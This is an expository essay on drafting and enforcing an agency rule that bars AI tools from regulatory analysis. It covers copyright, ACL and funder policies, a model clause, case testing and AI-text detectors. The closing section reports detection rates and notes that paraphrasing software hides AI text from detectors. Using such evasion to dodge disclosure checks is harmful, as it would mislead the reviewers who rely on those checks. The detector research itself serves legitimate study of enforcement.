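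### "De minimis" in copyright and publishing

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) applies the office's human authorship requirement to works that contain AI material. As the National Law Review notes, applicants must exclude AI content from their claim if it is "more than de minimis". *De minimis* means too small to matter legally.

In a June 2023 webinar, *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, the U.S. Copyright Office said that applicants must disclose an AI contribution if it would be creative enough for copyright on its own had a person made it. Robert Kasunic, the director of registration policy, said this was "not merely a quantitative question" but also one of quality, and that there was no fixed line between contributions that meet this test and those that don't.

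The officials worked through some invented examples:

- A publisher uses AI to check a textbook's spelling and grammar, number the pages, and produce a table of contents. All of this is de minimis.
- A children's author gets stuck six or seven times and has AI write two rhyming lines each time. He has to disclose the lines, although they may be a small part of the book.
- A novelist asks AI for character names, plot points, chapter titles and dialogue, then writes the book herself without using any of the AI's text. She has nothing to disclose.
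- A woman writes her memoir in Japanese and has AI translate it into English. The office would register the Japanese version and probably refuse the English one.

The EU exempts AI translations because the meaning is supposed to stay the same, but the Copyright Office won't register them because a machine chose the English expression. Neither is wrong, because the Commission wants to prevent deception and the Copyright Office is deciding what an author can own.

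The copyright test works badly for regulatory analysis because it depends on creativity. A single word has almost none, so changing "may" to "must" would be de minimis, even though it turns an option into a requirement. Copyright also doesn't protect facts or ideas. A person who wrote "Compliance would cost a small developer about $40,000 a year" probably couldn't claim copyright in that sentence, so the test would probably disregard it if an LLM supplied it, though it may be the most important finding in the preamble.

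The office kept this approach in a January 2025 report. According to Hogan Lovells' *US Copyright Office issues report on copyrightability of AI-assisted and generated works*, the office rejected the idea that the type of AI model should decide whether the output is copyrightable, declined to set a bright-line rule, and gave brainstorming and outlining as examples of assistance. infoDOCKET's *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) noted that the office also planned to supplement its 2023 guidance, so anyone borrowing the wording should check for a newer version.

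The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, uses the same Latin phrase for its "Human Authored" certificate. Under the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, a book qualifies if AI produced or changed no more than a trifling amount of its text. Authors may accept suggestions "at the word level" from ordinary spelling and grammar tools, but may not have AI rewrite full sentences. The Guild also says that a tool has done too much if it adds text or appreciably changes it, "rather than merely correcting errors".

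For most edits, the two explanations lead to the same answer. They conflict when a tool changes "may" to "must". The Guild allows suggestions at the word level, but this one does more than correct an error. An agency that copied only the first explanation would permit some of the most important edits a tool can make.

The Guild says that it mirrors the Copyright Office, and it largely does for text, but it has become stricter about ideas. When it launched the certificate in January 2025, using AI for research or brainstorming didn't disqualify a book whose text a person had written (Authors Guild, *AG Launches Human Authored Certification to Preserve Authenticity in Literature*). An early copy of the Guild's *Human Authored Certification* page still listed "brainstorming or research" among the minimal uses, but a later copy mentioned only research.

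The Authors Guild now accepts outlining and brainstorming with AI only "at a very high level". Using AI to develop characters or plot is outside "the spirit" of its certificate, even if none of the AI's words appear in the book. The Guild would therefore object to what the Copyright Office's novelist did, though she had nothing to disclose to the Office. It isn't clear how seriously it would object, because the definition she signs still covers only the text. An agency that wants to bar ideas from AI should say so in the definition, since analysts can't be expected to infer it.

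### Grades of assistance

The ACL has tried to solve this problem with a six-grade scale that covers both words and ideas. ACL (2023) introduced the scale for authors at its annual conference, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Cahill and colleagues kept the same grades in the society's current policy, which its executive last approved in September 2025. The publisher ACNS uses nearly the same scale.

| Grade | What the AI does | What the author must do | Example from the incident-reporting rule |
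|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Polishes or paraphrases the author's own content | Nothing, if the tool only proofreads | It corrects "the developer report" |
| Short-form input | Suggests words during typing | Nothing | It offers "minimal" after "the cost would be" |
| Literature search | Finds relevant work | Meet the usual standards for citations | It finds studies of hospital reporting |
| Low-novelty text | Writes about existing ideas | Say where the text is, and show that it is accurate and properly cited | It explains how aviation regulators collect incident reports |
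| New ideas | Suggests something that would earn a colleague credit | Disclose it, and look for earlier sources | It suggests exempting small developers |
| New ideas and new text | Supplies both the idea and the writing | No specific steps; the model can't be a co-author | It proposes the exemption and drafts the reasons |

This scale is useful for its test for new ideas. Authors have to consider whether they would credit a human colleague for the same suggestion. Most people can answer that without knowing anything about copyright or language models. The test also applies to the LLM's outline, even if none of the outline's words remain in the final text.

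The lower grades are less convincing for regulatory analysis. In 2023 the ACL saw no need to disclose predictive text because hardly anyone would use it to write something long and original. That was reasonable for a rule on authorship, but length isn't the only concern, because in experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, suggestions during typing changed the positions people took in their own writing. Literature search is also low on the scale, although it can determine most of an analyst's evidence.

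The first grade has a problem too. The ACL's 2023 organisers warned that authors who aren't fluent in English might not notice when polished text no longer matched their ideas, and might do better with simpler but more accurate wording. At the time, authors didn't have to disclose tools that only helped with language. The current policy exempts only proofreading tools from disclosure, which leaves it unclear whether an author must disclose that an LLM paraphrased a paragraph.

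The ACL uses the scale to decide what authors must disclose, so it doesn't need a sharp cut-off. Even the highest grade isn't clearly prohibited. The organisers discouraged it in 2023, and the current policy states only that a model can't meet the requirements for co-authorship. An exclusion rule needs a cut-off, and wherever the drafter puts it, some uses below it will influence the analysis more than some above it. For example, an LLM search that misses the best study could do more harm than an LLM-written paragraph of routine background.

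Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues that no single scale can work. A passage can be written by the author and edited by AI, or written by AI and carefully reviewed, and AI can contribute to the thinking without writing any of the text. Xexéo would describe each passage separately by its form, generation and evaluation, and add intent, control and traceability where readers need more detail. The only worked example is the paper itself, so there is little evidence on whether different people would describe the same passage in the same way. An agency using these descriptions would still have to decide which ones break its rule.

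Hosseini et al. (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, take the opposite view, that the line between assistance and writing is easy enough to find in practice. They accept that one can gradually become the other, but argue that generative AI gives users what they request, whether that is better grammar or new sentences.

An agency can't simply regulate the requests, because experiments by Abdulhai and colleagues and by Röttger and colleagues showed that a narrow request doesn't reliably keep a model from changing a writer's claims or exaggerating them. The request is good evidence of what the analyst intended, which matters if the agency is deciding whether to discipline her, but it is weaker evidence of what the software did to her text.

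The table below applies the four approaches to the same uses. Several entries are interpretations, because nobody wrote these rules for regulatory analysis.

| What the AI does | EU marking duty | Copyright Office | Authors Guild | ACL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a misspelling | No mark | Nothing to disclose | Allowed | Nothing to disclose |
| Changes "may" to "must" | Mark, because the meaning changes | Nothing to disclose | Unclear | Nothing to disclose, if a proofreading tool did it |
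| Translates the whole text | No mark | Refuses to register the translation | The translation needs its own certificate and would probably fail | No grade covers it |
| Supplies an outline, but no words in the final text | No mark on the final text | Nothing to disclose | Allowed only "at a very high level" | Disclose any new ideas |
| Writes a summary that goes into the text | Mark | Disclose, unless trifling | Not allowed, unless trifling | Say where it is |

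The four approaches fully agree only about the misspelling.

### Small uses that add up

A limit on size must also specify whether it applies to the document, each section or each person. If the agency allows AI to write up to 10% of a document, an LLM could write 600 words of the 6,000-word preamble, which could be the entire section on the choice of deadline. If the limit applies to each person, ten staff members could each have an LLM write 9% of the preamble, so that LLMs would write 90% of it.

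Repeated editing has the same effect. Suppose the analyst runs her draft through an LLM twenty times, and each time it replaces a random 5% of the words. Every pass is well below 10%, but the share of her own words that survives is:

(1 − 0.05)²⁰ = 0.36

The LLM has replaced almost two-thirds of the text. Real edits aren't random, so the figure would differ, but the agency would have the same problem with any limit that applies to one edit at a time. Under the Guild's wording, an author could likewise accept hundreds of word-level suggestions, and it's unclear when they stop being trifling.

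The drafter can close this loophole by counting all the changes between the last version that staff wrote without AI and the final text. That requires the agency to keep the earlier version. The count also misses ideas, which can add up in the same way. The analyst might ask an LLM for one more cost to consider, then one more objection, then one more option, and write up each answer in her own words. Each request seems minor, but after thirty of them, much of what the analysis covers came from the LLM.

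The ACL's policy for peer reviewers instead depends on who does the work first. Reviewers must read the whole paper and write "the content and argument" of the review themselves, and they may not use generative AI for the first draft. Cahill and colleagues consider it reasonable for reviewers to use AI afterwards to paraphrase their own text, as long as the tool keeps the review confidential. The ban on using AI for the first draft covers the outline and the thirty small questions, because both come before the argument exists. The policy doesn't stop an LLM from changing "may" to "must" while paraphrasing.

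A size limit can help with that last risk because small changes, even important ones, are easier to check, especially if the analyst has to approve each one separately. An agency could therefore allow AI to correct individual words in a finished draft but not to rewrite sentences, as long as the rule also forbids corrections that change the meaning.

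## Drafting a combined definition and testing it on cases

Definitions based on model type, function and contribution fail on different tools, so a drafter can combine them. The combined definition can rely mainly on a list of barred tasks, use model type to exclude harmless software, and include a small allowance for minor corrections, such as fixing punctuation.

Research funders already combine the three in rules for the experts who assess grant applications. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, sets out such rules in *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*. Assessors may use generative AI in their assessment only to refine the language of a review. Even then, they may not enter any part of the application or ask the tool to do any "understanding, summarising or evaluating".

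A similar rule from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023), bars reviewers from using "natural language processors", LLMs or other generative AI to analyse applications and write critiques. "Natural language processors" is vague enough to include grammar checkers, but reviewers can still use them on their email because the ban covers only work on the review.

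SBRI Healthcare, a British programme that funds medical innovation, has a stricter policy. Its *Acceptable Use of AI in an SBRI Application Process* (2026) tells assessors to avoid generative AI for the whole evaluation, including proofreading and formatting. The policy's terminology section states that it uses no special terms or definitions, so an assessor whose spell-checker runs on an LLM has to work out for herself whether she has broken the rule.

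Funders mainly want an expert's own opinion and protection for applicants' confidential information, so an agency needs to change their wording before using it to keep AI out of the analysis of rules about AI.

### A model clause

The clause below is an invented example for an agency whose main purpose is independence from AI and its makers.

1. Purpose. This rule keeps AI models, and the companies that make them, from influencing the agency's analysis of rules about AI.
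2. Barred tasks. In work on such an analysis, staff and contractors may not use a covered tool to:
   - choose, rank or leave out evidence, comments or options
   - summarise or interpret a source
   - supply or suggest a fact, estimate, argument, option or conclusion, or the wording for one

This applies even if none of the tool's output appears in the final text.
3. Covered tools. A covered tool is any software feature whose output comes from a model trained on data. A calculation on numerical data doesn't count if staff chose its variables and formula.
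4. Standard editing. Staff may use a covered tool to finish a word they have begun, or to correct spelling, grammar or form in text they have written. The tool must show each correction separately, and staff may accept only those that leave the meaning unchanged. Words that express a duty, a doubt, an amount or a time are part of the meaning.
5. Search, translation and transcription. Staff may search with a covered tool if they also run a search that doesn't depend on the same ranking, and don't rely on any answer the tool writes. They may use one to translate or transcribe a source if a person checks every passage the analysis relies on against the original.
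6. Unlisted tools. Staff must treat any feature that isn't on the agency's tool register as a covered tool.
7. Accessibility. Staff may use any tool they need because of a disability, once they have told the deciding official which one. The official may arrange for a colleague to check the results, but may not refuse the tool without offering an alternative that works as well.
8. Doubtful cases. The deputy general counsel is the deciding official. She answers questions about this rule within two working days and sends all staff the answer and her reasons, without naming the person who asked. Anyone who asks first and follows the answer has complied.

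### The barred tasks and the technology

The first paragraph states the clause's purpose, which helps people interpret the rest. If an analyst wonders whether she may use a model that a university built, she can see from the purpose that the clause is about AI models as well as companies. The paragraph also limits the clause to rules about AI. This makes the clause less of a burden, but it can be unclear whether a rule is about AI, for example if a rule on medical devices has one chapter on diagnostic software. The deciding official should settle such questions when the work starts, before staff have spent months using tools that the clause bars.

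A shorter second paragraph could bar any tool that "makes or suggests judgements", the phrase from the guidance on systematic reviews. It would be easier to remember and would cover tasks the drafters forgot to list. But staff would have to decide what counts as a judgement. The longer list names the steps at which a tool can influence an analysis, including those that leave no text.

A rule that protects only the last step would miss most of the ways AI can shape an analysis. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study of freelance workers and their clients, reports that several clients had told workers not to use AI for "making final decisions". The paper points out that this instruction leaves unclear which decisions count and ignores the earlier steps that shape the result. Under such a rule, an official could choose the three-day deadline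 by herself from a list of options that an LLM wrote.

The second paragraph covers staff and contractors but not the public. A company may write its comment with a chatbot, and researchers may have used an LLM to sort data for a published study. AI can therefore still influence the analysis through its sources, but closing this gap would require the agency to guess how thousands of outsiders had worked. UKRI and SBRI Healthcare both tell assessors not to speculate about whether an applicant used AI, and the same approach seems sensible for public comments.

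The third paragraph describes the technology so broadly that by itself it would bar spam filters and most search engines, but here it applies only when someone uses the tool for a barred task. Because the description is broad, staff don't have to identify the type of model, and the classifier trained on an LLM's labels is covered. But it also bars some useful tools that no AI company had any part in, such as a small comment sorter that the agency's own statisticians built.

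The exception for calculations lets the economist keep running her regressions. It must include the word "numerical", because otherwise someone could describe a comment sorter as a regression with words as its variables. An agency that cares mainly about accountable reasoning could delete the whole paragraph. The clause would then also cover keyword searches like Justin Fox's, but the agency would have to write new exceptions for calculators and databases.

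### The allowance for standard editing

A rule with no allowance for editing, like SBRI Healthcare's, spares people from deciding whether a change was a correction or a rewrite, and it prevents grammar checkers from turning "may" into "must". However, ordinary word processors now contain AI checkers, so many people would break the rule without noticing. It would also be hardest on staff who write in a second language.

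UKRI's phrase "language refinement" is too broad for regulatory analysis, because it could include rewriting a whole page. UKRI's separate rules for applicants list reducing the word count among the minimal uses of generative AI that applicants needn't disclose. A tool that shortens a cost estimate may well delete "perhaps", which would make the estimate sound more certain.

Drafters should also avoid the word "minor". Hwang and colleagues asked freelancers and clients for examples of major and minor uses of AI. Both groups consistently counted text editing as minor, including summarising as well as proofreading and spelling. An analyst who agrees could read "minor editing" as permission to summarise 3,000 comments with AI. The groups disagreed about other tasks. Clients all treated generating ideas as a major use, while many freelancers thought it was minor if they only wanted early inspiration.

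The model clause instead describes what the tool may do and how it must show its changes. The last sentence of the fourth paragraph lists four kinds of word for staff to look for, but the list isn't complete. For example, changing "developers" to "deployers" affects none of them but moves the duty to different companies. The general ban on changing the meaning has to cover such cases, and it only works if the analyst reads each correction.

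### What to do about unlisted tools

A tool register is a list of approved software, with the version, settings and permitted uses of each item. No register will be complete, because software companies add features all the time, so the clause needs a default for anything the register doesn't list.

The agency could permit every feature that isn't on the register, which would be convenient but would allow new AI features until somebody noticed them. Banning all unlisted features would be safer, but work would stop whenever an update renamed a button. The model clause takes a middle course by presuming that an unlisted feature contains a trained model. The analyst may still use a new grammar checker for standard editing, but may not ask it for a summary. If an unlisted search feature turns out to be a plain keyword search, the analyst will have run a second search unnecessarily.

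Some evidence suggests that a default makes rules clearer. Poudyal (2026), in *Mapping the Authorized Boundary*, applied 15 fixed cases of students using generative AI to the written rules of 20 Australian universities. The binding rules at Curtin University and RMIT University didn't mention generative AI in a way that settled the cases, so the answers depended on guidance. Curtin's guidance required students to have written permission by default. RMIT's guidance referred students to their course requirements and set no default for courses that had none. Poudyal couldn't find a supported answer for one of the 15 cases at Curtin and for ten at RMIT. This comparison covers only two universities, whose documents may differ in other ways. It shows that Curtin's default was clear but doesn't show whether it was the right one.

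### Exceptions for disabled staff

An analyst who can't type may depend on speech recognition, and a blind analyst may use a program that describes charts. Both programs may contain trained models, and describing a chart could count as interpreting a source. In the United States, the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to make reasonable accommodations for disabled employees, so a clause with no exception for such programs could put the agency in breach. A lawyer should check this paragraph against the law that applies to the agency.

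Existing rules handle accessibility in three ways:

| Rule | What it allows | Problem for an agency |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | Accessibility technology "may be granted an exception", and the reviewer must tell an official about it before use | The rule doesn't say how the official should decide |
| SBRI Healthcare | Only non-generative tools that process information locally | Speech recognition writes text, so it may count as generative, and some tools work only online |
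| SFWA | Accessibility tools that do nothing the Nebula guidance forbids | It gives nothing extra to someone who needs a barred function |

SBRI Healthcare's requirement for local processing protects confidentiality but does little for independence.

Under the model clause, as at NIH, the person names the technology she uses. The deciding official doesn't need to know about the disability itself, because the office that normally arranges accommodations can confirm the need. The person may start using the tool as soon as she names it, so she doesn't lose days of work waiting for an answer.

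One objection is that this exception could let in the influence that the rest of the clause keeps out. Suppose an analyst with severe dyslexia asks to use an LLM to summarise long studies. The summaries could leave out the studies' limits and warnings, just as they could for any other analyst. The official could offer software that reads the studies aloud, or a colleague who reads them with her, if either works as well for her. If neither does, the clause lets her use the LLM, and a colleague checks the findings she relies on. This makes a small part of the work less independent, which seems a fair trade-off, particularly if the agency pays for the colleague's time instead of expecting the analyst to do the extra checking.

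### Who decides doubtful cases

No wording will settle every case, so someone needs the authority to decide the unclear ones. For the Nebula Awards, SFWA gives this job to an awards commissioner. An author who disagrees with the commissioner can appeal to SFWA's rules committee and then to its board. An agency probably needs only one level of appeal, since an analyst with a deadline can't wait for three decisions.

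The choice of official matters because some candidates have conflicts of interest. The head of the project is under pressure to finish and may approve too much. The technology office knows the software best but may have chosen and bought it. A senior lawyer outside the project has less of a conflict but will need technical advice.

However, people might not ask her. For *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected 694 documents on generative AI from 101 American universities, identified nine recurring rules, and discussed them with 20 students and 20 teachers. Rules about the instructor's authority or approval appeared at all 101 universities. One student avoided asking because she didn't want to learn that AI was forbidden while everyone else was using it. A teacher thought approval was reasonable in principle but impractical in a class of 200.

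The eighth paragraph tries to deal with both problems. Staff learn the answer without learning who asked, and one published answer can settle the question for everyone. The promise that a person who asks first has complied is a safe harbour, which Hwang and colleagues recommend for freelance platforms because workers feared punishment even for permitted uses. But if the official gives a bad answer, the agency can't discipline the analyst who followed it, and it may have to redo part of the analysis.

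A rule's tone may also affect whether people are open about using AI. Mehreen and colleagues found that students were inclined to hide their use of AI when a rule described it as dishonesty, whereas a rule that made them responsible for errors in AI output encouraged them to check it. The findings come from interviews with a small number of people, who chose which rules to discuss, so they don't show how often wording changes behavior. Still, a drafter loses nothing by leaving words such as "cheating" out of the clause.

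### A worked example

Suppose the analysis of the incident-reporting rule for AI developers is 12,000 words long. All the figures in this example are invented. The analyst used software in six ways:

- She accepted 140 one-word spelling corrections, which is 1.2% of the text.
- She accepted 900 words from autocomplete, or 7.5% of the text, in phrases of several words.
- She searched a database whose ranking model returned 400 studies, and read the first 20.
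- She read a machine translation of a foreign statute and described it in her own words.
- She used software to transcribe a hearing of 18,000 words, and described the testimony in her own words.
- She had an LLM summarise 3,000 comments, totalling 600,000 words, in 1,600 words. She used the summary to decide which objections to answer but copied none of it.

The table compares the model clause with one version of each of the three kinds of definition. The contribution-based version bars any use that supplies more than 5% of the words in the final text.

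| Use | Model type: ban on generative AI | Function: ban on tools that make or suggest judgements | Contribution: 5% word limit | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrections | Permitted, if the checker only offers listed words | Permitted | Permitted (1.2%) | Permitted as standard editing |
| Autocomplete | Barred | Barred where a phrase makes a claim | Barred (7.5%) | Barred where it suggests a claim or its wording |
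| Ranked search | Permitted | Barred | Permitted (0%) | Permitted only with a second kind of search |
| Translation | Barred | Usually permitted, but barred where the original is ambiguous | Permitted (0%) | Permitted if someone checks the passages she relied on |
| Transcription | Unclear | Usually permitted | Permitted (0%) | Permitted if someone checks the passages she relied on |
| Summary of comments | Barred | Barred | Permitted (0%) | Barred |

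The word limit gives the strangest results. Five per cent of 12,000 words is 600, so the analyst has accepted 300 words too many from autocomplete. Some of the accepted words may be in standard phrases such as "notice of proposed rulemaking", and she can comply with the limit by rewording any 300 of them. The LLM's summary of the public comments doesn't count towards the limit, yet it had far more influence than the standard phrases. It averaged about half a word per comment, so it left out nearly everything the public wrote, and the analyst answered only the objections it included.

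Changing the limit doesn't help. At 10%, the rule would permit all six uses. At 1%, the limit would be 120 words, so the rule would bar the spelling corrections as well as the autocomplete, and would still count the summary as zero words.

The model clause bars the summary because it covers tools that choose among comments, whether or not their output appears in the final text. It also bars the useful part of that work. At five minutes each, reading all 3,000 comments would take one person more than six weeks. An agency that can't spare the time could limit the clause to the largest rules about AI or find more readers, but it shouldn't adopt the clause and then ignore it.

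The clause is also less certain than it looks in the table. It permits a phrase such as "notice of proposed rulemaking", which contains no claim, but the analyst can't limit autocomplete to such phrases, so in practice she would have to turn phrase suggestions off. The agency could instead give her a fixed list of standard phrases to insert, which involves no trained model.

### How fixed cases test a rule

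A drafter knows what she meant by a clause, which makes it hard for her to see how others will read it. To measure the difference between intended and perceived meaning, Hwang and colleagues collected real AI policies from freelancers' clients and showed them to 100 freelancers. Each freelancer read one policy from each of five categories, ranging from no AI to full automation, and said how much AI they thought each policy allowed.

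The freelancers overestimated what the strict policies allowed and underestimated what the generous ones did. The effect size d was 0.38 for policies that banned AI and 0.74 for those that allowed it only for minor tasks. The freelancers intended to follow the policies as they understood them, so better enforcement wouldn't have corrected the misunderstanding. They weren't entirely to blame for it, because some clients' "no AI" policies still allowed AI for drafting or administrative work.

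Hwang and colleagues recommend putting examples of permitted and barred uses side by side. The Research Funders Policy Group, which speaks for UKRI, Wellcome, Cancer Research UK and other British funders, issued its *Funders joint statement* in September 2023, but added a definition of generative AI tools and examples of what applicants may and may not do only in June 2026.

Poudyal's study shows how to use such examples as a test. Each case describes exactly what a student did, and the conduct stays the same while the rules change. Twelve cases combine four kinds of help (an outline, rewritten language, one AI paragraph kept in the essay, and a largely AI-written first draft) with three kinds of disclosure (full, none, and a false declaration). The other three cover invented references, an outline for an assignment that explicitly banned AI, and a search for sources that the student then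 checked.

Applying 15 cases to 20 universities gave 300 classifications:

- 120 (40.0%) were clearly prohibited.
- 97 (32.3%) were potential breaches, where a rule might apply but its scope was uncertain.
- 27 (9.0%) were permitted with conditions.
- 56 (18.7%) were indeterminate, meaning that the documents gave no supported answer.
- None were clearly permitted.

Poudyal counted a use as clearly permitted only if the rules allowed it without conditions. Many universities allowed AI once a teacher had approved it or the student had acknowledged it, so the last figure doesn't mean that all the universities opposed AI.

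The results for individual cases are more useful to a drafter. Each row below adds up to 20 universities, and the student disclosed the AI use in the first four cases:

| Case | Permitted with conditions | Potential breach | Clearly prohibited | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Rewritten language | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| One AI paragraph | 5 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Largely AI-written draft | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
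| Search for sources, then checked | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Outline, although the assignment banned AI | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The rules covered AI-generated text that stayed in the essay much better than AI help that left no text in it. Most universities' documents did not address using AI to make an outline or search for sources, partly because universities wrote many of the rules to deal with authorship and plagiarism, which are about text. An agency that borrows university wording would have the same gap in its rules.

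An explicit ban on AI in the assignment produced the same answer everywhere. Disclosure changed surprisingly little, since 14 of the 20 classifications stayed the same when the student who had AI rewrite her language did not disclose it. A drafter should therefore say plainly whether disclosing a use makes it acceptable. Under the model clause, disclosure does so only for the accessibility tools in the seventh paragraph.

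All these numbers depend on one researcher's reading of the documents. Poudyal used an AI agent to find evidence and suggest classifications, and personally reviewed 201 of the 300. A second person, who used no AI and couldn't see the first classifications, then classified a sample of 75. The two sets of classifications matched on 43, or 57.3%.

Some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for this:

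kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the two people agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed. Poudyal reports a kappa of 0.395, which implies a chance agreement of about 29.5%. That is how often the two would have agreed if each had handed out the labels at random but used every label as often as they really did:

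(0.573 − 0.295) ÷ (1 − 0.295) = 0.39

So their agreement was about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect, which Poudyal calls moderate. With only 75 cases, the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.244 to 0.539).

Half of the 32 disagreements were about whether a use was clearly prohibited or only a potential breach, which matters less to a student who wants to stay out of trouble. But in another ten, Poudyal had found no supported answer and the second reader thought the rules permitted the use with conditions, so the second reader would probably have called fewer than 18.7% of the cases indeterminate. The contrast between outlines and drafts is large enough that it probably doesn't depend on the reader, though the exact percentages might.

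The 20 universities aren't a representative sample, and Poudyal collected their public documents on only two days in July 2026. The study tested the documents' wording, so it can't show how universities would treat a real student.

### Testing the model clause

An agency can run the same kind of test on a draft in an afternoon. The drafters write 15 or 20 cases and record the answer they want for each. Then several colleagues who didn't help with the draft mark every case as "permitted", "barred" or "ask first", and name the paragraph of the draft they relied on. With so few answers, looking at each disagreement is more useful than calculating kappa.

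The drafters should include cases that leave no text, and some that they expect to go wrong. For the model clause, these might be:

| Case | Answer the drafters want | Answer from the wording |
|---|---|---|
| A text-to-speech program reads a study aloud | Permitted | Permitted, since reading aloud isn't a barred task |
| An AI answer appears above the search results, and the analyst ignores it | Permitted | Permitted, if she also does a second kind of search |
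| A colleague in another office has an LLM summarise the comments and emails her the result | Barred | Unclear, because the analyst herself used only email |
| The agency's spam filter removes some emailed comments | Barred | Unclear, because no member of staff chose to use the filter on comments |
| An LLM looks for mistakes in the finished cost estimate | The drafters disagree | Barred, because it suggests changes to an estimate |

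Everyone agrees on the right answer for the emailed summary and the spam filter, but the clause is worded too unclearly to give it. The drafters disagree about the error check itself. Some want to catch a misplaced decimal point, while others worry that the model will steer the staff's attention, and rewording the clause won't resolve that disagreement.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PolicyCraft*, built a system to help groups tell these two problems apart. People first vote on whether a particular use should be allowed, whatever the current rule says, then propose or revise rules. The researchers tested it in two university courses where students wrote the rules on generative AI. Students who used the system reached more agreement and wrote rules with more support than students who used a version that didn't guide them through cases. The students had to follow the rules they wrote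 but faced no outside lobbying, so an agency may find agreement harder to reach. Voting on the error check before arguing about the clause would at least show the drafters that they disagree about accuracy and independence, which they have to settle among themselves.

The drafters can fix the other two cases, the emailed summary and the filtered inbox, by adding a few words to the second paragraph so that staff may neither use a covered tool for a barred task nor rely on a result that the agency or a contractor got from one. But if a blind analyst used a permitted program to describe a chart, the new words would also bar her colleagues from relying on what she told them about it. The drafters therefore need to add an exception for tools that the seventh paragraph allows, and to test all the cases again after each change.

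## Checking compliance and keeping the definition current

An exclusion rule can give the right answer in every test case and still be hard to enforce, because a test case states exactly what the analyst did. In real work, her supervisor sees a finished cost estimate and has to find out how she produced it. The evidence he needs depends on the definition:

| Definition | What would show a breach | Where to find it | What could escape notice |
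|---|---|---|---|
| Model type | The tool contained a barred model on the day she used it | The supplier's documents and a dated record of use | A model that the supplier replaced without telling anyone |
| Function | She used the tool for a barred task | Her request and the tool's reply | A question she asked on her own phone |
| Contribution | The tool produced or changed too much of the text | The drafts from before and after | An outline that she put into her own words |
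| The model clause | A trained model did a barred task, and no exception applied | All of these, plus her notes of any required checks | Any use that left no record |

The finished text contains almost none of this evidence. But the text is the easiest thing to check, and several companies sell software that is supposed to recognise AI writing.

### What AI detectors get wrong

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI-text detectors on 50,156 peer reviews of scientific papers. The study started with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. LLMs then polished these reviews, expanded key points taken from them, or wrote reviews of the same papers from scratch.

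Three of the detectors are free programs that use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. The simplest, LogLikelihood, calculates an average:

score = [log P(1st word) + log P(2nd word | 1st word) + …] ÷ number of words

A high score suggests that an LLM wrote the text, because LLMs tend to choose likely words. The best of the three, Fast-DetectGPT, caught only about 70% of the fully generated reviews in the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied instructions. It also flagged 4.6% of the polished reviews. This method might do worse on regulatory analysis, where people use many predictable phrases from the law, such as "notice of proposed rulemaking".

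The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, learned from large collections of human and AI writing. They label each text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human", and they did much better:

| Kind of review | Pangram labelled "AI" | GPTZero labelled "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote all of it | 0% | 1% |
| A person wrote it and an LLM polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| An LLM expanded a person's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
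| An LLM wrote all of it | 98.3% | 95.8% |

Suppose an agency permits LLM polishing, and its staff hand in 200 short memos that they polished as the rule allows. The expected number of false accusations is:

Pangram: 200 × 0.031 = 6.2

GPTZero: 200 × 0.034 = 6.8

If an LLM wrote another ten memos from scratch, Pangram would probably flag all ten. About six of the 16 flagged memos would then be from people who had followed the rule.

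The risk of a false alarm also depends on which LLM the analyst used. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews that GPT-5 had polished, but 5.5% of those polished by one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reviews run through translation software into another language and back also produced false alarms, at rates of about 1% or more.

Corrections from Grammarly, a writing checker, caused fewer problems. Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion it made on 100 human reviews, and Pangram labelled 89 of the corrected reviews "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". This is encouraging for the model clause, which permits separate corrections but not general polishing. But with only 100 reviews, the true rate of false "AI" labels could still be as high as about 3%.

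A total ban has the opposite problem, because detectors can miss the polishing it prohibits. The agency could treat "Mixed" as a violation too, but Pangram labelled 74.7% of the polished reviews "Human", and GPTZero labelled 10.5% that way. At those rates, if staff polished 200 memos with AI, Pangram would miss about 149 and GPTZero about 21. GPTZero would miss fewer, but it would also wrongly flag about two of every 200 people who had used no AI.

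People can also disguise AI text with programs that paraphrase it. After one such program rewrote the fully generated reviews, Pangram labelled only 44.6% of them "AI" and another 48.2% "Mixed". Paraphrasing also caused GPTZero to flag 65.6% of the polished reviews, so an analyst who had done nothing wrong could look guilty if she used such a program to avoid a false accusation.

These rates apply to reviews of about 350 words. A 12,000-word analysis contains roughly 34 passages of that length, so if an LLM had polished all of it, Pangram might flag about one passage by mistake (34 × 0.031 = 1.05). An agency could act only when the detector flags much of the document. In 2026, NeurIPS, another AI conference, rejected 178 position papers, or 18.4% of those submitted, based on the share of each paper that Pangram flagged. It also used other safeguards, such as authors' declarations about AI.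 But a 50% threshold for flagged text would miss an analysis in which an LLM wrote only the section on the choice of deadline.

The agency might do better by training a detector on its own documents. Saha and colleagues tried this with peer reviews. Their best classifier caught nearly all the AI reviews and flagged only 1.4% of the polished ones, as long as its training data included examples from the same LLMs. When they left one Qwen model out of the training data, the classifier flagged 11.5% of the reviews that model had polished. An agency would therefore have to keep retraining its detector as new LLMs appeared.

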